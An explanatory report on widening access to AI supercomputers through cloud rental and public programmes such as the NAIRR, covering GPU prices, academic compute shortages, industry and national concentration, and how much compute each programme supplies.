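# Widening access to AI supercomputers through cloud platforms: effects on safety, misuse and market concentration

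## What does it mean to widen access to AI supercomputers through the cloud?

An AI supercomputer is a large group of specialised chips, connected by a fast network, that work together on a single job. Developers use these machines to train large AI models, by adjusting the models' parameters on large amounts of data, and then to run the finished models for users, which is called inference. Both jobs use computing power, usually called "compute". Few organisations can afford an AI supercomputer, but many more can rent part of one by the hour from a cloud provider, a company that runs data centres and sells the use of them over the internet.

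Even rich AI companies often rent computing power instead of building their own data centres. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) attributes this to the upfront cost of building and to economies of scale, because frontier models, the most capable at a given time, need data centres with tens of thousands of chips. The biggest providers are the hyperscalers, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, whose data centres run all kinds of software. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave and Nebius, are newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips.

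### What the customer rents

The basic unit of an AI supercomputer is the accelerator, a chip built for the parallel arithmetic used in AI. Most accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs), and the industry still uses one of them, Nvidia's H100, as its price benchmark. The H200, B200 and B300 are later Nvidia chips.

Providers usually mount eight accelerators in one server, or node. For example, *Amazon EC2 P5e instances are generally available via EC2 Capacity Blocks* (2024), from Amazon's cloud arm, Amazon Web Services (AWS), describes a node with eight H200s and a network connection of up to 3,200 gigabits per second. Many nodes on such a network make a cluster, and a very large cluster is an AI supercomputer.

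The network matters because each chip handles a share of the data or the model during training, and the chips have to exchange results at every step before any of them can continue. On slow links they spend much of their time waiting, so a hundred nodes scattered across a continent are a poor substitute for a hundred in one building. Smaller jobs can avoid this problem. For example, a customer can often fine-tune a modest model, which means training an existing model a little further, on a single node.

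### Three levels of service

Cloud companies sell this hardware at three levels, and the customer's freedom shrinks from one to the next.

At the lowest level, infrastructure as a service (IaaS), the customer gets the bare machine or something close to it and installs its own software. The customer can train a model from scratch or adapt an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can copy and modify). It also needs engineers to keep the machines working.

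The next level up is the managed training platform, where the provider sets up the software, schedules the jobs and deals with failing machines, while the customer brings its code and data. Holori, a third-party price tracker, listed eight H100s as raw hardware at $55.04 an hour in its April 2026 entry, *AWS p5.48xlarge Price*. Its February entry, *ml.p5.48xlarge*, listed the same number of chips at $63.30 an hour through SageMaker, AWS's managed platform, which is 15% more.

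At the top level, customers have no direct access to the hardware. They send text to a finished model through an interface and pay by the token, a fragment of a word. The company that runs the model can log requests, refuse some of them and withdraw the model. Heim and colleagues exclude this level from their definition of a compute provider, which covers raw hardware and managed platforms flexible enough for customers to define their own use.

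Customers move between levels. Kawale and Srivastav (2026) report in *Artificial intelligence's next big bottleneck in India is a very small chip* that Juspay, a payments company in Bengaluru, runs about 95% of its AI-assisted coding on freely available models on GPUs it controls. Its costs then stay the same however much its programmers use the models, and it doesn't have to go through a model company to use the GPUs.

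### How renting works

A new customer's first obstacle is often a quota, which limits how much hardware it may run at once. Under AWS's *Amazon EC2 service quotas*, each account starts with default limits in each region, and requests that would exceed them fail unless the customer obtains an increase. Google Cloud's quotas vary by project and may rise as a customer's use grows, but the company warns that a quota does not guarantee that hardware will be available. Google Cloud also sets a quota in each region for each GPU model offered as discounted capacity that it can take back, and a further quota caps the customer's GPUs worldwide.

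A customer's GPU quota can be zero. In a forum post, *Unable to increase GPU quota*, a Google customer described trying to get one small GPU to fine-tune a Korean speech model, at an expected $35 to $140 a month. The console offered a new value "between 0 and 0", and the system automatically rejected a request made by another route. One complaint doesn't show how often this happens, but it does show that a published price doesn't guarantee access for every customer.

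A customer can buy capacity on demand within its quota, paying by the hour with no commitment, if the provider has machines free. Spot or "preemptible" capacity is cheaper because the provider may take it back at short notice, so it suits jobs that save their progress often. Nebius changes its spot prices as often as every 15 minutes.

Reserving capacity gives customers more certain access. With AWS's *Capacity Blocks for ML*, a customer can book nodes up to eight weeks ahead but cannot cancel the booking. AWS places the nodes close together on a fast network. One organisation can hold at most 256 nodes on a given date, or 2,048 GPUs at eight per node. InfoQ (2026) quoted a user who said these reservations were "really the only way" to get such machines from AWS, because on-demand capacity was so rarely available.

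Prices below are in dollars per GPU-hour, which is the use of one GPU for one hour. They come from Nebius' *AI Cloud pricing*, AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing* and CoreWeave's North American price list. CoreWeave lists prices per node, so its prices are divided by eight to get a price per GPU.

| Provider and date | Terms | H100 | H200 | B200 | B300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nebius, November 2026 | On demand | 4.50 | 5.40 | 8.50 | 9.50 |
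| Nebius, November 2026 | Preemptible, from | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| AWS, August 2026 | Reserved, main US regions | 5.19 | 5.97–6.87 | 12.36 | 14.04 |
| CoreWeave, June 2026 | On demand | 6.16 | 6.31 | 8.60 | no price listed |
| CoreWeave, June 2026 | Spot | 2.46 | 2.62 | 4.26 | 4.48 |

AWS charges the same rate per chip for a single H100 as for a node of eight, so a small reservation carries no penalty at list price. Large and patient buyers do better by leaving the list behind. CoreWeave offers up to 60% off its on-demand prices for committed use, which would bring an H100 down to about $2.46. That is close to the $2.35 that one-year H100 contracts had reached by March 2026 according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, an industry analyst's survey of more than 100 buyers and sellers. SemiAnalysis also warns that posted prices lag behind the contract market, where most of the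 money changes hands. (It has a stake in that market, since it sells price data and helps to arrange rentals.)

The largest clusters have no list price. According to SemiAnalysis, AI companies sign four- to five-year contracts for 24,000 to 48,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, or more, at a time, often before the data centre is running, and have considerable influence over its design. Sometimes a hyperscaler signs the contract with a neocloud and resells the capacity to the AI company. This is a different market from the one where a university department would spend a grant for three months of computing.

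Rented compute has not become steadily cheaper. In June 2025, AWS's *Pricing and usage model updates for Amazon EC2 instances* (2025) announced cuts of up to 45% in the on-demand price of H100s. Reserved prices then rose. AWS's reserved rate for an H100 in Ohio was 32% higher in August 2026 than in March 2025, after a July increase that the Miami Herald put at about 20% for some chips. Such increases also raised prices for customers with negotiated discounts because, according to InfoQ, the discount is usually a percentage of the list price.

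Scarcity has been as much of a barrier as price. When SemiAnalysis tried to rent as few as 64 H100s or H200s in early 2026, half the providers it asked had none left. Indian founders and investors told Kawale and Srivastav in October that they could often afford GPUs but waited three or four months to get them. Mint's *Indian AI startups face margin squeeze* reported around early December that GPU rents had risen by 20% to 70% in a year. It quoted an executive at the Mumbai provider Neysa as saying that customers now sign for at least three years to protect themselves.

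There is some evidence that the rental market is turning. *Some AI Startups Rented Too Much GPU Power* (Faisal, 2026) relays brokers' reports that some start-ups are reselling capacity they cannot use and that multi-year rents are falling. The brokers were speaking to another publication, so this second-hand account carries less weight than the price lists, though what it describes would be an unsurprising result of so many three-year contracts.

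Long contracts also weaken the case for renting. Mint gives the price of a server with eight H100s in India as 25 to 40 million rupees, or about $280,000 to $440,000 at 90 rupees to the dollar. Renting eight H100s from Nebius on demand, round the clock, costs about $315,000 a year. A buyer also has to pay for electricity, cooling and staff, but buying may still be cheaper for anyone who will keep the chips busy for several years. Renting makes most sense for people who need a lot of compute for a short time, and a tight market serves those customers worst.

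### From hours to FLOP

Researchers and regulators measure training runs in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. To get from a bill in GPU-hours to a total in FLOP, one needs the speed of the chip and its utilisation, the fraction of that speed it reaches in practice while it waits for data and for other chips. Nvidia rates the H100 at 989 trillion FLOP per second for the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. At 40% utilisation, an hour's work is:

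989 × 10¹² × 0.40 × 3,600 ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

As of September 2025, the research group Epoch AI's largest published estimate for a training run was 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Dividing by the hourly figure gives about 350 million GPU-hours, or about 146 days on 100,000 H100s. Renting the chips alone would cost about $1.6 billion at Nebius's on-demand price, or a little over $800 million at SemiAnalysis's one-year contract price. Neither sum covers the experiments and failed runs that precede the final one. The estimate is more than a year old, and the largest runs since may well be bigger.

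The estimate depends on the assumptions used. At 30% utilisation the same run needs about 470 million GPU-hours, and a newer chip does more in an hour than an H100 does. But the orders of magnitude are robust, and they show a large gap between customers. Renting one node of eight H100s from Nebius for a week costs about $6,000 and provides 1.9 × 10²¹ FLOP, roughly one part in 260,000 of that training run. Reserving AWS's maximum of 2,048 H100s for four weeks would cost about $7 million and provide 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Completing the run at that scale would take nearly 20 years.

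Anyone with a quota and a credit card can therefore rent enough compute through self-service cloud platforms to run and modify existing models and to train small or medium ones. A frontier training run requires a negotiated contract, so the provider knows the customer's name.

### Four meanings of "democratising AI"

Companies and governments often describe cheaper compute as a way to "democratise" AI. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) found that people use the term for four different aims: letting more people use AI, letting more people help develop it, sharing its profits more widely, and giving more people influence over how society governs it. These aims can conflict. For example, if the public wants access to some AI systems restricted, following its wishes would limit who can help develop them.

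Cheaper compute directly helps people both use and develop AI. An organisation that cannot afford a commercial model, or does not want to send it confidential data, can run an open-weight model on a rented GPU. For development, Seger and colleagues list cloud services and grants of cluster time among the ways to include smaller groups. But those groups lack more than compute. They also need data, skills, a good internet connection and often someone to organise the work. More than 1,000 volunteers spent a year creating BLOOM, an open language model that works in 46 languages, with coordination from the AI company Hugging Face and money from the French government.

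The effect on profits is indirect. A start-up that rents GPUs may earn revenue it could not otherwise have earned, but part of that revenue goes to the provider. Seger and colleagues discuss different methods for sharing AI profits: taxation, philanthropy, or a binding promise by AI companies to give away part of any profits that reach a substantial fraction of world output.

The word "democratise" is most misleading when applied to governance. A customer who rents a thousand GPUs has no vote on what the provider charges, whom it refuses or which risks an AI company may take with the public. People who are affected by AI but rent nothing have even less influence. For democratising governance, Seger and colleagues have in mind legislation, public consultation and assemblies of citizens chosen by lot, none of which results from lower GPU rental prices.

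One objection is that access is itself a check on power. Emad Mostaque, then head of Stability AI, defended the open release of his company's image model by arguing that no "centralised, unelected entity" should control such a powerful technology. Seger and colleagues reply that this leaves open who should make such a high-stakes decision, and how. The objection is weaker still for rented compute, because users keep a model they have downloaded but lose access to rented compute if the provider chooses not to renew it.

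Seger and colleagues conclude that wider access is good only to the extent that it matches the interests and values of the people it affects, and that "broad accessibility" would often be a more honest term. For compute in particular, they ask anyone who provides significant amounts to weigh the risks against the benefits first, because limits on compute can make it harder for malicious actors to build or modify large models.

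Weighing the benefits of wider access against the harms is difficult because good and bad customers rent the same thing. A university can test a model for dangerous behaviour on the same node that a fraudster could use to fine-tune one to write fraudulent emails, and an IaaS provider leaves the choice of software to the customer. Both customers also depend on the provider, which can raise the price, refuse a quota increase or close the account. This dependence puts the university's research at risk, but it also lets the provider stop the fraudster.

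## Who can use large AI clusters today?

A self-service cloud customer can rent a node of eight GPUs, but a typical academic AI researcher works with about four. The largest clusters belong to companies, and most of them are in the United States.

### What academics have

*$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) surveyed academic AI researchers about the GPUs they could use for a single project. The typical respondent could use four at a time for days, and some could use four for weeks or 8 to 16 for days. The most common chips were the RTX 3090 (a desktop gaming card), the A6000 (a workstation card) and the A100 (the predecessor of the H100). Only 10% of respondents had access to H100s, and 85% had no budget for cloud compute.

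The survey had only 50 respondents, from 35 institutions, and about 60% of them were PhD students. It ran for three weeks in April 2024 and recruited through word of mouth, Twitter and academic Slack channels. People short of GPUs may have been more willing to answer. The 85% figure is therefore rough, but the sample would have to be very skewed for most academics to have a cloud budget.

The respondents' access to computing hardware also varied a lot. One in Oman said that GPUs were hard to find in the Middle East, while one in Switzerland expected a national programme to provide 10,000 H100s for the country's universities. A professor at an American liberal arts college had four RTX 3090s in a desktop computer and no cluster.

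Newer and larger studies suggest that the number of GPUs used per project has changed little. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined 5,889 papers on foundation models (large general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots) from eight conferences in 2022–2024 and surveyed 229 first authors. The median accepted paper used four GPUs, and most projects used between one and eight throughout the period. The mean was 46 because a few projects used far more. Papers also tend to understate GPU use. Where a comparison was possible, 46% of surveyed authors reported using more GPUs than their paper stated, and 15% reported fewer.

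The chips have improved. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2026) collects GPU details from papers at three leading conferences on natural language processing (NLP). The median hardware had a rated speed of 91 trillion FLOP per second in 2020 and 1,248 trillion in 2025, the same as four A100s. Only 11.7% of the 2025 papers that gave a GPU count used nine or more, which is more than a standard node holds. Some of these papers came from industry, where the hardware was better, so the academic median is probably lower.

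The largest machines improved faster than researchers' hardware. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) gives the rated speeds of the leading systems since 2019. In mid-2020 the leader was Summit, a US government machine with about 38,000 times the speed of the median NLP paper's hardware. By March 2025 it was Colossus, owned by Elon Musk's company xAI, and the ratio was about 160,000. The ratio roughly quadrupled in five years, even though researchers' hardware became 14 times faster. The 2020 ratio is less certain because only about 15% of that year's papers gave enough detail to be counted.

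There is less evidence on cloud budgets. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) still relied on the 2024 survey in November 2026.

To see how far four GPUs are from the frontier, take Epoch AI's estimated training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP again. On four H100s at 40% utilisation, it would take:

5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.40) ≈ 3.2 × 10¹¹ seconds ≈ 10,000 years

On four A100s, it would take about 32,000 years.

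### What four GPUs can do

Most academic AI research does not involve training a large model from scratch. Between 70% and 80% of respondents to a survey by Khandelwal and colleagues used their GPUs for fine-tuning, inference or training small models, and 57% used them to analyse existing models. Only 17% had pre-trained a model (given it its first, general training on a large dataset), and those models had fewer than a billion parameters.

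Academics could do more pre-training than many of them assume. Khandelwal and colleagues timed a few training steps for several well-known models on different sets of GPUs, then multiplied the result to estimate how long a full run would take. They also searched for the software settings that made each run fastest. The table gives their estimates, in days, for four sizes of Pythia, a family of open language models from 2023.

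| Parameters | Four RTX 3090s | Four A100s | Four H100s | Eight H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 6 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 billion | 77 | 18 | 8 | 4 |
| 2.8 billion | 485 | 71 | 31 | 15 |
| 6.9 billion | 1,769 | 170 | 69 | 32 |

The original developers trained the one-billion-parameter model on 64 GPUs for three days, or 192 GPU-days. Four A100s would need an estimated 72 GPU-days, or 18 days of training. A university group that can wait a few weeks could therefore train a small language model, although a real run would take somewhat longer than the estimate, and research usually requires several runs. The model is also tiny by current standards, since the frontier run above would take about 260,000 times as much compute.

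Memory is another limit. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that the largest disclosed parameter counts have stayed near one trillion for three years. Storing a trillion parameters at 16 bits each takes two terabytes, while four A100s with 80 gigabytes each hold 0.32 terabytes. Even at four bits per parameter, which loses some accuracy, the model would need 0.5 terabytes. So a researcher with four A100s can study many open-weight models in detail but cannot load the largest ones, let alone fine-tune them.

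Research on modest hardware can still be influential. Chen and colleagues found that the fifth of papers with the most GPU capacity in 2020–2023 accounted for 84–90% of reported capacity but only 27–32% of citations. After they adjusted for factors such as topic and venue, ten times more capacity was associated with a rise of about 3.5 percentile points in a paper's citation ranking, so compute seems to give the average paper a small advantage.

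Citations can't measure research that nobody was able to do, though. Khandelwal and colleagues give the example of CLIP, a 2021 model that learned to match images with text. Researchers first credited its success to its training objective, but controlled experiments about three years later showed that the objective mattered less than they had thought. Such experiments require training several comparable models from scratch. Khandelwal and colleagues argue that the field would have explored more alternatives if smaller groups could have afforded such experiments.

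### Who trains the leading models and owns the clusters

Companies now produce almost all of the leading models. Of the 95 notable models that Stanford HAI counted for 2025, 87 came from industry, five from collaborations between industry and academia, and one from academia alone. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba released 42 between them. The count uses a list that Epoch AI compiles by hand, based on criteria such as state-of-the-art performance, historical significance and citations. The list is incomplete, and selecting for state-of-the-art performance favours organisations with the most compute. But the shift towards industry is much too large for the selection to explain. An earlier study that Pilz and colleagues cite put the academic share of large-scale models at about 65% in 2012 and 10% in 2023.

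Ownership of the hardware has also shifted toward companies. Pilz and colleagues compiled a dataset of about 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to early 2025, each with at least 1% of the performance of the leading system at the time it started up. Companies' share of the total performance rose from about 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, while the share owned by governments and universities fell from about 60% to 15%. Joint projects made up the rest. The largest known public system, El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, had 22% of the performance of Colossus.

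The dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The true private share is probably higher than the dataset shows, because governments disclose more about their machines than companies do. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of public clusters has grown 1.8-fold each year, while that of private clusters has grown 2.7-fold.

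### The gap between countries

In March 2025, the United States had about 75% of the computing performance in the dataset and China had about 15%. American systems had 17 times the performance of those in the European Union. Epoch AI reported the same American and Chinese shares for May 2025 and described Germany, Japan and France, traditional leaders in scientific supercomputing, as marginal. These figures are more than a year old, and Stanford HAI estimates that global AI compute has grown 3.3-fold each year since 2022, so new construction could have changed the shares considerably.

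AI computing appears more concentrated than computing in general. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) puts the American share of all data-centre capacity at roughly 50%. The number of data centres in a country is a misleading measure of its AI computing power. Stanford HAI lists 529 in Germany and 449 in China, although China has far more AI supercomputing power.

A country without its own AI supercomputers may still have a commercial cloud on its territory. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) lists cloud regions, the locations from which a provider sells its services, for several Asian countries. AWS, Google and Microsoft all have regions in Singapore, South Korea and India, and have opened or announced them in Indonesia. China has large domestic providers, including Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent. Providers do not offer every chip in every location,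 so a region may lack the accelerators used for AI. Supply can also be short where there is a local region, and Indian start-ups have waited three or four months for GPUs.

Most African countries have fewer options. *Mapping the Artificial Intelligence Divide in Africa* (2026) counts more than 140 large data centres on the continent, 64 of them in South Africa. Until recently, AWS and Microsoft had no African data centres outside South Africa, so companies and researchers usually rented compute in Europe or the United States. This is partly because cloud companies prefer to build where the grid is stable, and much of West and Central Africa has blackouts every day.

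Renting abroad works well enough for many training jobs. For example, a researcher in Nairobi can send data to a cluster in Europe and download the finished model. It works less well for data that isn't allowed to leave the country, or for services that need a quick response. It also leaves the customer subject to another government's decisions. The United States has restricted exports of AI chips to China, and Pilz and colleagues point out that it could also block chips for other countries' national computing projects if those projects threatened its lead.

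Access also varies widely within countries. *An Empirical Analysis of High-Performance Computing Education in Germany* (2026) found a local computing cluster at 86% of the universities it examined but at only 21% of the universities of applied sciences, which focus more on teaching and professional training. Many of these clusters consist mainly of CPUs and would be of little use for AI. *Institutional Research Computing Capabilities in Australia* (2025) reports that Australian institutions have an average of 355 GPUs per 1,000 active users of their research computing.

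### Why an open cloud does not close the gap

Several obstacles prevent the cloud from helping most of these people. Without those obstacles, a researcher whose university owns four GPUs could rent 400 for a week, and a company in a country without a cluster could use one elsewhere.

Price is one reason universities that use GPUs every day prefer to own them. In 2024, Khandelwal and colleagues found that a university could buy a machine with eight A100s for less than $200,000, while reserving the equivalent from AWS for five years cost about $650,000. They also estimated that training the billion-parameter Pythia model once, using four H100s for eight days, would cost about $600 in hardware if the university owned the GPUs. Renting four H100s from Nebius for eight days would cost about $3,500 at its November 2026 on-demand price. The real difference is smaller, because the $600 leaves out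 electricity and staff and assumes that the machine stays busy for five years.

Few academics can pay for the short, large jobs that suit renting best. Using 500 H100s for a week would cost about $380,000 at the same Nebius price. Pilz and colleagues note that renting more than a few thousand chips can be too expensive for academics even for short periods. AWS's largest four-week reservation costs $7 million. According to Allen and Taufer, the median leading research university in the less-funded US states spends less than that on computing research in a year ($6.1 million). The median at comparable universities in other states is $14.9 million, so the reservation would use almost half of it.

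Customers who can pay for cloud computing may still find no capacity to rent. Long commitments secure capacity and discounts, but universities can rarely make them on grants that last two or three years. The usual alternative is a university cluster, where users wait in a queue. One respondent told Khandelwal and colleagues that waits lasted up to two or three days, and another said they grew much longer before conference deadlines. Twelve of the 87 German university clusters require a peer-reviewed proposal, and another ten serve only particular research groups.

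Using a cluster well also takes skill. Training the billion-parameter Pythia model on four H100s would take 23 days with default settings, compared with eight days with better ones. At Nebius's price, a team that did not know how to find the better settings would pay about $9,900 instead of $3,500. These figures are for a single machine. Training across many machines is harder, and academics get little chance to learn it, since 41% of respondents said their institution's cluster could not run one job across several machines.

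Funding rules can make renting even harder, since researchers can't spend an equipment-only grant on cloud computing. Even when a grant covers both, a purchased server still works after the money runs out, while rented access ends. Khandelwal and colleagues asked how large cloud budgets were but not why, so their survey can't show how many of the 85% faced such rules and how many found the cloud too expensive.

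Grants have also become harder to win. Allen and Taufer report that the US National Science Foundation funded 19% of proposals in the 2025 financial year, down from 26%. Applying takes time and administrative support, which researchers with heavy teaching loads at smaller institutions often lack. That lack matters even when the computing is free. Between 2014 and 2023, researchers at the leading research universities made up about 71% of the users of US national research computing and used roughly three-quarters of the computing time. Some of that concentration is expected because those universities do much of the country's research, but it also suggests that a lower price alone would not bring in many researchers from elsewhere.

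## How do public programmes widen access, and how much do they supply?

Some governments give researchers computing time free or below the market price. The main American programme is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), led by the National Science Foundation (NSF). Researchers submit one application, and the programme matches them with time on existing university supercomputers or with services donated by technology companies.

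### How the NAIRR developed

A federal task force recommended a pilot in 2023, and the NSF launched it in January 2024 under an executive order from President Biden. President Trump later revoked the order, but the pilot kept running, according to FedScoop's *Senators take another swing at bill to codify federal AI resource*. It was due to expire in January 2026 but is becoming a permanent part of the NSF's research infrastructure (Government Executive, 2026).

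By September 2026 the pilot had supported more than 800 research projects and had over 25 private and non-profit partners, according to NSF. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) counts about 900 research teams and educators across all 50 states. The figure was about 400 after the first 18 months, so growth has sped up.

On 1 September 2026 the NSF announced an operations centre, which the San Diego Supercomputer Center will lead with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. It will run a single portal, coordinate the organisations that supply resources, and train users. The award is $35 million over five years, but NSF's call for bids, *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025), rules out spending it on buying or running the hardware that researchers use. The supply of compute therefore still depends on what other federal programmes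 fund and what companies donate.

In August 2026, NSF announced $100 million for a separate programme that may add some hardware, the State and Regional AI Infrastructure Hubs. The hubs are partnerships in which universities, state and local governments, companies and philanthropists expand access to compute in their region. If all the money went on servers at the Indian prices that Mint reported, it would buy roughly 1,800 to 2,900 H100s. The real number will be lower because the hubs also have to provide data and train people.

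Congress has not yet established the NAIRR in law. The CREATE AI Act would do so and add datasets, training and test facilities to its computing resources. The House version had passed the full committee by June 2026, according to the House Science Committee's *H.R. 2385, CREATE AI Act* (2026). Two senators from each party introduced a Senate version on 29 April. The American Institute of Physics' bill tracker, *Creating Resources for Every American To Experiment with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), listed no further Senate action as of June.

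Neither chamber had passed the bill at that point, and it will lapse if it is not enacted before this Congress ends in early January 2027. Supporters would then have to introduce it again. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will control both chambers of the next Congress. The bill has sponsors in both parties, so it could still pass after the change of control. Until it does, an administration could wind down the NAIRR without asking Congress to repeal anything.

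### How a researcher gets an allocation

*Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) describes how to apply as of January 2026. The project must involve AI, and everyone on the team must work through an eligible organisation based in the United States. Most resources don't require American citizenship. The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *NAIRR Program* lists universities, non-profits and government bodies as eligible, along with start-ups and small businesses that hold federal grants. Applicants need an institutional email address, so an independent researcher with only a Gmail address cannot apply.

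A team that has never used such a machine can first apply for a start-up project. Reviewers decide within two weeks, and an approved team gets access to one resource for up to three months to test its code and measure how much compute the full project would need.

The main application is at most three pages long. It explains the scientific goal, the team's experience and the support the team needs, and must show how the team calculated its request. In one worked example, each student in a class of 150 uses a GPU for ten hours a week over two weeks, so the class needs 3,000 GPU-hours on at least half an A100. The NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions* sets no upper limit on requests.

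At least two reviewers then assess the proposal, in a roughly monthly cycle. They consider whether the project fits the programme's aims, the method is feasible, and the team is ready to start and needs the resource. Dahan and colleagues list a lack of experience at a similar scale among the common weaknesses of proposals. Weighing experience is a sensible way to avoid wasting GPU time, but it favours groups that already have access to large machines. The start-up projects only partly solve this problem, because three months on one resource gives a team little experience of running large jobs.

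Successful proposals go to a matching committee with a representative from every provider. The committee can change the amount or offer a different resource. A team may receive time on a university supercomputer, cloud computing from a company such as Microsoft or Voltage Park, or free use of models from OpenAI or Anthropic. Because companies sit on the committee, they see many of the proposals, but applicants who want only government-funded resources can ask the programme to hide theirs from private partners.

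Applicants hear the result within three months. Successful applicants get their accounts one to three weeks later and have 12 months to use the allocation. They must publish their research products openly and report on their progress, and the programme lists each project on its website.

It is hard to tell how selective this process is. *Overview of NSF's Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure* (Antypas, 2025) reported more than 600 requests and 350 approved projects by April 2025. The rejection rate could be well below the roughly 40% these numbers suggest, because some of the remaining requests may still have been under review.

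Many AI researchers never apply for time on national supercomputers. *Final Report of the 2024 NSF Workshop on Envisioning National Resources* (Gil and Jha, 2024) summarises two days of discussion among AI researchers and supercomputing specialists. Participants said that many of their colleagues did not know about these machines or thought them too much trouble to learn. Exploratory work is also hard to describe in a proposal, since a failed experiment can change the plan, and a shared queue may not deliver results before a conference deadline. A small cluster in the researcher's own laboratory is always available, although a graduate student may have to spend days repairing it.

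The workshop reflects its participants' views and did not measure how common these problems are. But Antypas, who then directed the NSF office responsible for research computing, drew a similar lesson from the pilot's first year, that access may need to be faster and more interactive.

### How much compute the NAIRR supplies

The federally funded machines that Dahan and colleagues list have 1,360 H100-class GPUs between them. Running them all for a year at 40% utilisation would provide:

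1,360 × 8,760 hours × 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP

A frontier training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, Epoch AI's estimate, would use about 29 years of this supply. The roughly 900 older A100s on the list would increase the supply by about a fifth.

This is an upper limit, because some of the machines also serve other NSF users. The GPUs are spread over five systems and could not work efficiently on one job. The largest system, Vista in Texas, has 608 GPUs and would need about 66 years to complete the run.

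Private donations add less computing power than one might expect from the number of partners. NSF announced that Voltage Park would give one million H100-hours. These would cost $4.5 million at Nebius's on-demand price and provide 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 1/350 of the frontier run. Spread over a year, they would keep about 114 GPUs running.

Most applicants do not want to train a frontier model, so the average share per project is a fairer measure of supply. The programme has taken on about 360 teams and educators a year. If they split the 1,360 GPUs equally, each would have a little under four H100s for a year. A typical academic already uses about that many GPUs, although few academics have H100s. The real shares are very unequal, and a course needs far less than a research project.

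Khandelwal and colleagues estimate that four H100s could train the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model about five times in a year. A group with only desktop GPUs couldn't train it even once in that time. The NAIRR can therefore bring many academics up to the level of a well-equipped laboratory, but nowhere near that of the leading companies.

### Programmes in other countries and in California

The UK has concentrated its money on a few machines. Its AI Research Resource began with Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge. Isambard-AI, which became fully operational in July 2025, has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, each combining an H100-class GPU with a conventional processor. Dawn has about 1,000 Intel GPUs. Researchers apply through calls for proposals and pay nothing for the time they win. In January 2025 the government promised to expand the resource's capacity at least 20-fold by 2030.

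The EU shares the cost of its machines with member states through the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking. By October 2025 EuroHPC had selected 19 "AI factories", supercomputing centres with extra staff and services for AI users. Start-ups and small companies can get free computing time there for research and innovation. The largest machine in the network, JUPITER in Germany, has about 24,000 GH200s, but it also serves climate science, physics and other fields.

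The planned "AI gigafactories" would be much larger, with around 100,000 advanced chips each. The European Commission announced them in February 2025 as part of a €20 billion investment plan that also relies on private money, but had not opened the formal call for proposals by the end of the year. A gigafactory with the equivalent of 100,000 H100s could complete the training run Epoch AI estimated in about five months, so the gigafactory plan is the only one of these schemes designed for frontier-scale training.

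India subsidises commercial computing instead. Under the IndiaAI Mission, which the government approved in March 2024, private providers offer GPUs through a public portal and the state pays up to 40% of the bill. Start-ups, academics, students and public bodies can apply. By late 2025 the portal covered more than 38,000 chips, at an average subsidised price of about 65 rupees an hour, or $0.72 at 90 rupees to the dollar. Nebius charges $4.50 an hour for an H100 on demand, but the Indian average includes cheaper and slower chips. The subsidy hasn't ended the long waits for GPUs in India.

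California has only a plan. A state law signed in September 2025 provides for a consortium to design CalCompute, a public cloud for research and other work in the public interest, and to report by 1 January 2027. The scheme takes effect only if the legislature funds it, and the law does not specify the number of chips, the price or detailed rules on who may use CalCompute.

The next table converts the larger programmes' computing capacity into FLOP, assuming 40% utilisation all year. The British, European and Indian chip counts are from 2025. The Indian total is an overestimate because it counts every chip as an H100.

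| Programme | Chips | FLOP a year | Time for a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR, H100-class GPUs | 1,360 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 29 years |
| UK, Isambard-AI | 5,448 | 6.8 × 10²⁵ | 7 years |
| EU, JUPITER | about 24,000 | 3.0 × 10²⁶ | 20 months |
| India, IndiaAI portal | about 38,000 | at most 4.7 × 10²⁶ | at least 13 months |

A single project could use more of JUPITER's total than of India's. JUPITER is one machine, so in principle it could work on a single model for 20 months if it had no other users. India's chips belong to many providers in different data centres, and most of the chips could not be combined on one job. The Indian programme suits many start-ups that each need a few GPUs.

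The comparison also understates total US resources because the NAIRR row leaves out the Department of Energy's largest supercomputers, which are far bigger but mainly serve other purposes.

### Building machines or buying cloud time

A government that will use a supercomputer steadily for several years probably saves money by building one instead of renting chips. Isambard-AI cost about £225 million (roughly $300 million at $1.33 to the pound), or about $55,000 per chip. Renting an H100 for a year costs about $39,000 at Nebius's on-demand price and $21,000 at SemiAnalysis's one-year contract price. The purchase price therefore equals 1.4 to 2.7 years of rent. Running costs and idle time reduce the savings, but researchers commonly use a supercomputer for five years or more.

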